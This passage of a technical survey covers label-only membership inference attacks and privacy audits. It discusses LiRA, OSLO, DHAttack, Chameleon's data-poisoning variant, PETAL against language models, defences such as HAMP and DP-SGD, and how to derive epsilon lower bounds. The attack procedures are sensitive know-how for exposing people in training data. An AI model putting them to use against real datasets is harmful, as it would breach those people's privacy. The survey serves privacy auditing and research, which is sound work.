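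Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr took this concern much further in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). (Tramèr also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They argue that any average over a dataset can hide a serious breach. Their example is an absurd "defence" that publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. The larger the dataset, the better this defence looks on average, even though that person never has any privacy.

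Real models have a milder version of the same problem. LiRA, a strong confidence-based attack, compares the target model's score for a record with the scores from shadow models trained with and without that record. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, it identified about 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but its true-positive rate for the most vulnerable image was 99.9%.

Measuring the leakage of individual images in this way took 20,000 models. To train fewer models, Aerni and colleagues used *canaries*, records that the tester plants to stand in for the most vulnerable ones. They typically used 500 images with random wrong labels and trained 64 models, each on data that included a random half of the canaries. Mislabelled canaries suit label-only attacks particularly well because a model that labels a photograph of a cat "truck", as the tester did, has very probably trained on that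 photograph.

HAMP is a recent defence that combines changes to training with confidence masking, which replaces the scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. Against HAMP, they used a version of the augmentation attack with 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image. On ordinary images, LiRA identified 2.1% of members and the attack identified almost three times as many, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the canaries, the attack identified 28.5%, over ten percentage points more than LiRA. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reproduced the 28.5% with a separate implementation.

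Even so, 28.5% probably understates the leakage. When Aerni and colleagues gave LiRA the unmasked scores, it identified more than twice as many canaries as the label-only attack. They suspect that a label-only attack that uses more computation, such as one that measures boundary distance, could close this gap. A tester who tries only an attack that needs little computation may therefore overestimate the protection that masking provides.

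The table compares HAMP with three other defences, several versions of DP-SGD and an undefended model. The two middle columns give the percentage of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the canaries, Aerni and colleagues adapted both the attack and the type of canary to the defence.

| Defence | Ordinary images, LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
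| HAMP | 2.1 | 28.5 | 88.0 |
| RelaxLoss (keeps the training loss above a threshold) | 2.2 | 74.1 | 88.6 |
| SELENA (trains on the answers of models that never saw the record) | 6.8 | 52.7 | 92.9 |
| Data-free distillation (trains the final model on synthetic images) | 1.3 | 72.2 | 91.8 |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7 | 2.7 | 88.3 |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2 | 9.5 | 91.1 |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8 | 63.2 | 91.8 |
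| None | 13.4 | 100.0 | 94.1 |

Data-free distillation looks safer than HAMP when tested on ordinary images, but it leaks far more about the canaries, so ordinary images give a misleading ranking of the defences. Label-only attacks aren't needed to test every defence. RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation don't obviously mask the model's confidence scores, and LiRA was enough to expose the canaries in all three.

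DP-SGD did much better than HAMP at similar accuracy, even though it gave no useful formal guarantee at these settings (ε was above 3,000 for the medium version and above 10^8 for the high one). The papers that proposed the rival defences did not show this because none of them included a comparison with a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. But raising DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% increased the share of canaries identified from 9.5% to 63.2%, which is worse than SELENA's result at a higher accuracy.

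## Using label-only attacks in a privacy audit

A privacy audit has to determine whether an attacker could confidently identify anyone in the training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues scored their attacks by balanced accuracy, which can't show this because it is an average.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses two imaginary attacks to show how balanced accuracy can hide a privacy failure. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users without error and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but attack B is practically useless, while attack A completely exposes the 0.1%. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 label-only paper, which they list among the work that relied on the wrong measure.

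An attack can have better-than-chance balanced accuracy without reliably identifying members. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 92% test accuracy and ran a simple attack that calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every record was a non-member, so the attack was reliable only for ruling out membership.

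"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, along with the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the loss attack identified no members.

The gap attack also does badly on this measure. Against a model with 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, its false-positive rate is 60%, and it has no threshold that an attacker could adjust to lower that rate. The attacker could reduce it to 1% only by keeping a random one in sixty of the "member" guesses, which would identify 1.7% of members.

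### What the 2021 attacks achieve at low false-positive rates

Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could succeed at low false-positive rates. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the existing ones could not. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1%, attacks based on boundary distance identified 1.1% of members, compared with 1% for random guessing and 16.2% for LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' confidence-based attack.

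At these rates, the chance that a flagged person is a member depends on how common members are among the people tested. If half the tested records are members, about 52% of the records flagged by the boundary attack are members, compared with 94% for LiRA. If an attacker instead tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members, each attack wrongly flags 99 non-members. The boundary attack also flags about one member, so a person it flags has a 1% chance of being a member. LiRA flags about 16 members, which raises the chance to 14%.

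The 2021 finding that labels are nearly as good as scores therefore applies to average accuracy. LiRA also calibrates its test to each record, while the boundary attack uses one threshold for all records, so the missing scores may not explain the whole difference between the two attacks.

### Calibrating the attack for each record

A single threshold fails because, as Xu observed, typical images lie far from the decision boundary whether or not the model trained on them. Raising the threshold therefore never removes all the non-members. Peng and colleagues set the boundary attack strictly enough to flag only 4.4% of their CIFAR-10 test records as members, and 39% of the flagged records were still non-members.

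LiRA compares the target model's loss on each record with the losses of shadow models trained with and without that record. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group of losses, computes the likelihood of the target model's loss under each distribution, and takes the ratio. A typical image has a low loss in both groups, so a low loss from the target model does not count as evidence of membership.

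OSLO, the one-query attack by Peng and colleagues, applies a similar idea to labels:

1. The attacker trains several models of different architectures on data like the target's, leaving out the records to be tested. Some are *source models* and the rest are *validation models*.
2. The attacker uses the source models to work out how to alter the image so that a classifier gets it wrong, and increases the alteration step by step.
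3. The attacker stops when the validation models' confidence in the correct label falls below a threshold. The alteration is now about large enough to fool a model that never trained on the image.
4. The attacker sends the altered image to the target. If the target still gives the correct label, the attacker calls the original image a member.

A lower threshold in step 3 means larger alterations and fewer false positives. On a CIFAR-100 model, OSLO identified 18.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the older label-only attacks identified at most 2.7%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the figures were 6.7% and 0.3%. MemGuard does not stop OSLO because MemGuard does not change the label.

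OSLO doesn't require knowledge of the target's architecture, but the target's training method matters. Peng and colleagues tested it on a model that had undergone adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a model robust. With ordinary surrogate models, the attack flagged more than half of the non-members as members. After they trained the surrogates the same way as the target, it identified 15.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.7%. An auditor should match the target's training method and then check the false-positive rate on known non-members.

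*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents DHAttack, which measures the distance to the decision boundary in one fixed direction. The attacker blends the image towards plain white in 30 equal steps and notes the step at which the label changes. The attacker repeats this on 256 shadow models that never trained on the image. If the label changes at a later step on the target than on nearly all the shadow models, the image is probably a member.

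The table shows the best results Li and colleagues report for each attack on one CIFAR-10 model. Trajectory combines boundary distance with the losses of a local copy of the target, measured at different stages of the copy's training. YOQO (*You Only Query Once*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sends the target one altered image, chosen so that shadow models label it correctly only if they trained on the original.

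| Attack | Queries per record | AUC | Members identified at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 300 | 0.700 | 0.17% |
| Boundary distance (2021 paper) | 6,500 | 0.725 | 0.19% |
| Trajectory | 1,000 | 0.730 | 0.34% |
| YOQO | 1 | 0.718 | 0.18% |
| DHAttack | 30 | 0.719 | 1.56% |

DHAttack has a slightly lower AUC than the boundary attack, but it identifies eight times as many members at the low false-positive rate. On two other architectures, it identified 2.58% and 2.93% of members with 50 queries. These rates are still low, and they come from models with train-test gaps of 24 to 33 points. DHAttack also has trouble with data other than images, where there is no obvious equivalent of a white image to move towards. On purchase records, it identified 0.34% of members, against 0.21% for the best older attack.

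An attacker who can tamper with the training data can identify more members. In Chameleon, the attacker adds mislabelled copies of a record until models that never trained on the true version misclassify it, while models that did still classify it correctly. The attack then needs 64 queries per record, and it identified up to 17.5 times as many members as earlier attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacker has to adjust the number of copies for each record. When Chaudhari and colleagues combined the older label-only attack with an existing poisoning method that adds the same number of copies for every record, the true-positive rate fell to zero.

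*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) may need fewer queries than older attacks to test a whole dataset. It copies the target model once, using about as many queries as older attacks need to test 1% of the training records, and does everything else offline. The decision rule is worth checking before reimplementing the attack, because the rule stated in the paper labels records *close* to the boundary as members, the opposite of the other attacks.

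### Turning an attack into a lower bound on epsilon

Auditors can also use an attack to test a claim of differential privacy. "The attacker calls this record a member" is one of the outcomes that the guarantee covers. Its probability is the true-positive rate if the record was in the training data and the false-positive rate if it wasn't. The true-positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, which gives

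ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

Many guarantees also allow a small failure probability, δ, which the auditor subtracts from the true-positive rate before dividing.

OSLO's true-positive rate of 18.9% at a 1% false-positive rate gives a lower bound on ε of ln(18.9), or about 2.9. But Peng and colleagues measured those rates on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so the 1% is only ten false positives. One-sided 95% confidence limits put the true-positive rate at no less than about 17% and the false-positive rate at no more than about 1.7%, which lowers the bound to about 2.3. The correction matters even more at lower false-positive rates. OSLO's 6.7% at 0.1% gives 4.2 before correction and about 2.4 after it, because the 0.1% is a single false positive. With samples of this size, even an attack that made no mistakes could not show that ε is above 5.8.

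The bound is valid only under certain conditions:

- **Random membership.** The auditor must decide at random which records go into the training data. Otherwise, the attack may be picking up some other difference between the two groups.
- **A threshold fixed beforehand.** If the auditor tries many thresholds on the test records and reports the best one, luck inflates the result. Peng and colleagues varied the threshold to trace out OSLO's curve, so the 2.3 above illustrates the arithmetic and is not a certified bound.
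- **Independent trials.** The usual confidence limits assume that one guess tells you nothing about the next, but guesses about many records in one model all depend on the same training run.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* avoids the last problem by training 200 models with a planted record and 200 without it. This takes a lot of compute, and even with 400 models, a perfect attack would show only that ε is at least 4.2, using the same 95% limits. Auditors often get higher figures by testing several hypotheses at once or by assuming that the errors follow a Gaussian curve. The paper warns that these shortcuts can inflate the estimate and sometimes invalidate it, but it uses both for its main results to make them comparable with earlier audits.

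A high lower bound on ε also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can identify members. Differential privacy is symmetric, so an attack that reliably rules people out can also produce a high bound. For example, if a model classifies every training record correctly, the gap attack can rule out anyone whose record the model misclassifies. With 1,000 members, all classified correctly, and 1,000 non-members, 400 of them misclassified, the corrected bound is about 4.8. That is twice the bound from OSLO's results, although the gap attack can't confidently identify a single member. An audit should therefore report both error rates as well as ε.

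### Why a failed attack does not prove privacy

An attack gives only a lower bound on ε, so a low result may just mean that the attack was weak. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* tested CIFAR-10 models trained with a guarantee of ε = 10. The estimate was 0.47 when the planted record was a mislabelled image, but 2.93 when it was an artificial record built along the direction in which the training data vary least. These tests used the model's loss, but label-only attacks have the same problem.

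The paper also shows how a defence can defeat the test. It proposes a filter that drops the most unusual records during training, up to 10% of the data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the label-only attack identified 28.5% of planted records under HAMP but only 0.95% under the filter. The filter does protect the planted records, because the model stops training on them, but the result is weaker evidence about the records that remain. The researchers also examined those records and found none as exposed as a planted record in an unfiltered model. They say that their measure is no guarantee against all possible attacks, and that stronger tests may find more leakage.

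### Language models that return only text

For a language model, label-only access means seeing the text the model generates but not its probabilities. Boundary distance doesn't work as well here, because changing one word of a prompt can change the next word the model generates, whether or not it trained on the text.

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETAL, which estimates the token probabilities that the attacker can't see. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a text, asks for the next token (a word or part of a word), and measures how close in meaning the answer is to the real one. If the text continues with "mat" and the model outputs "rug", the model probably gave "mat" a fairly high probability too. The attacker repeats this for every token and converts closeness into probability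 using a relationship learned from an open model, GPT-2 XL. A text that the model seems to predict well was probably in the training data.

He et al. tested PETAL on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, with WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 4.9% of members, with an AUC of 0.64. The same kind of attack using the true probabilities identified 6.2%, with the same AUC. Older label-only attacks, which altered the prompt, identified at most 1%. PETAL did much better on a medical chatbot fine-tuned from a small Llama model, identifying 20.7% of the fine-tuning texts. Fine-tuning usually repeats texts more often than pre-training does.

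The WikiMIA result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's members describe events from before the model's release and its non-members describe later ones. An attack could therefore score well by detecting which texts are recent. He and colleagues reply that telling old texts from new ones is useful in practice. Even if it is, it isn't evidence that the model memorized anything, and the date split rules out a bound on ε. They also report results on MIMIR, which takes members and non-members from the training and test portions of the same collection. PETAL's AUC on Pythia-6.9B there ranged from 0.54 for web pages to 0.87 for code. An auditor can check any such benchmark by training a classifier on the texts alone, without the language model. If the classifier can tell the groups apart, the attack's score is not safe evidence of leakage.

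*LOMIA* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends label-only attacks to models that take both images and text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) argues that the privacy or copyright question is usually whether the model trained on anything about a particular person or work. It argues that testing one text at a time misses this question, and proposes testing for it directly.

### How realistic the threat is

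Some researchers think the field overstates the danger. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), for example, argues that the attacks look much weaker under realistic assumptions. Much in the results above supports this view. When one person in a hundred is a member, even LiRA is wrong about most of the people it flags. Li and colleagues add that LiRA's usual implementation assumes an attacker who has all the target records at once, and that each new batch of records requires training new models. The attacks are also weaker when models overfit less. On two traffic-sign models with train-test gaps of 7 and 8 points, DHAttack identified 0.16% and 0.68% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where guessing would identify 0.1%.

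Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a success if it can reliably expose even a few people in a sensitive dataset, however poorly it does on everyone else. Their CIFAR-10 model had a gap of only 8 points between training and test accuracy, but LiRA still identified about ten times as many of the model's training members as earlier attacks did at low false-positive rates.

For deciding whether to release a model trained on medical records, the worst case is the better guide, because a model's owner seldom knows what an attacker already knows. In the 2021 paper's example of the two medical studies, the odds of membership are even, and an attack with LiRA's CIFAR-10 error rates would be right about 94% of the people it flagged. The critics are right about the typical person, and an estimate of expected harm should use a realistic share of members.
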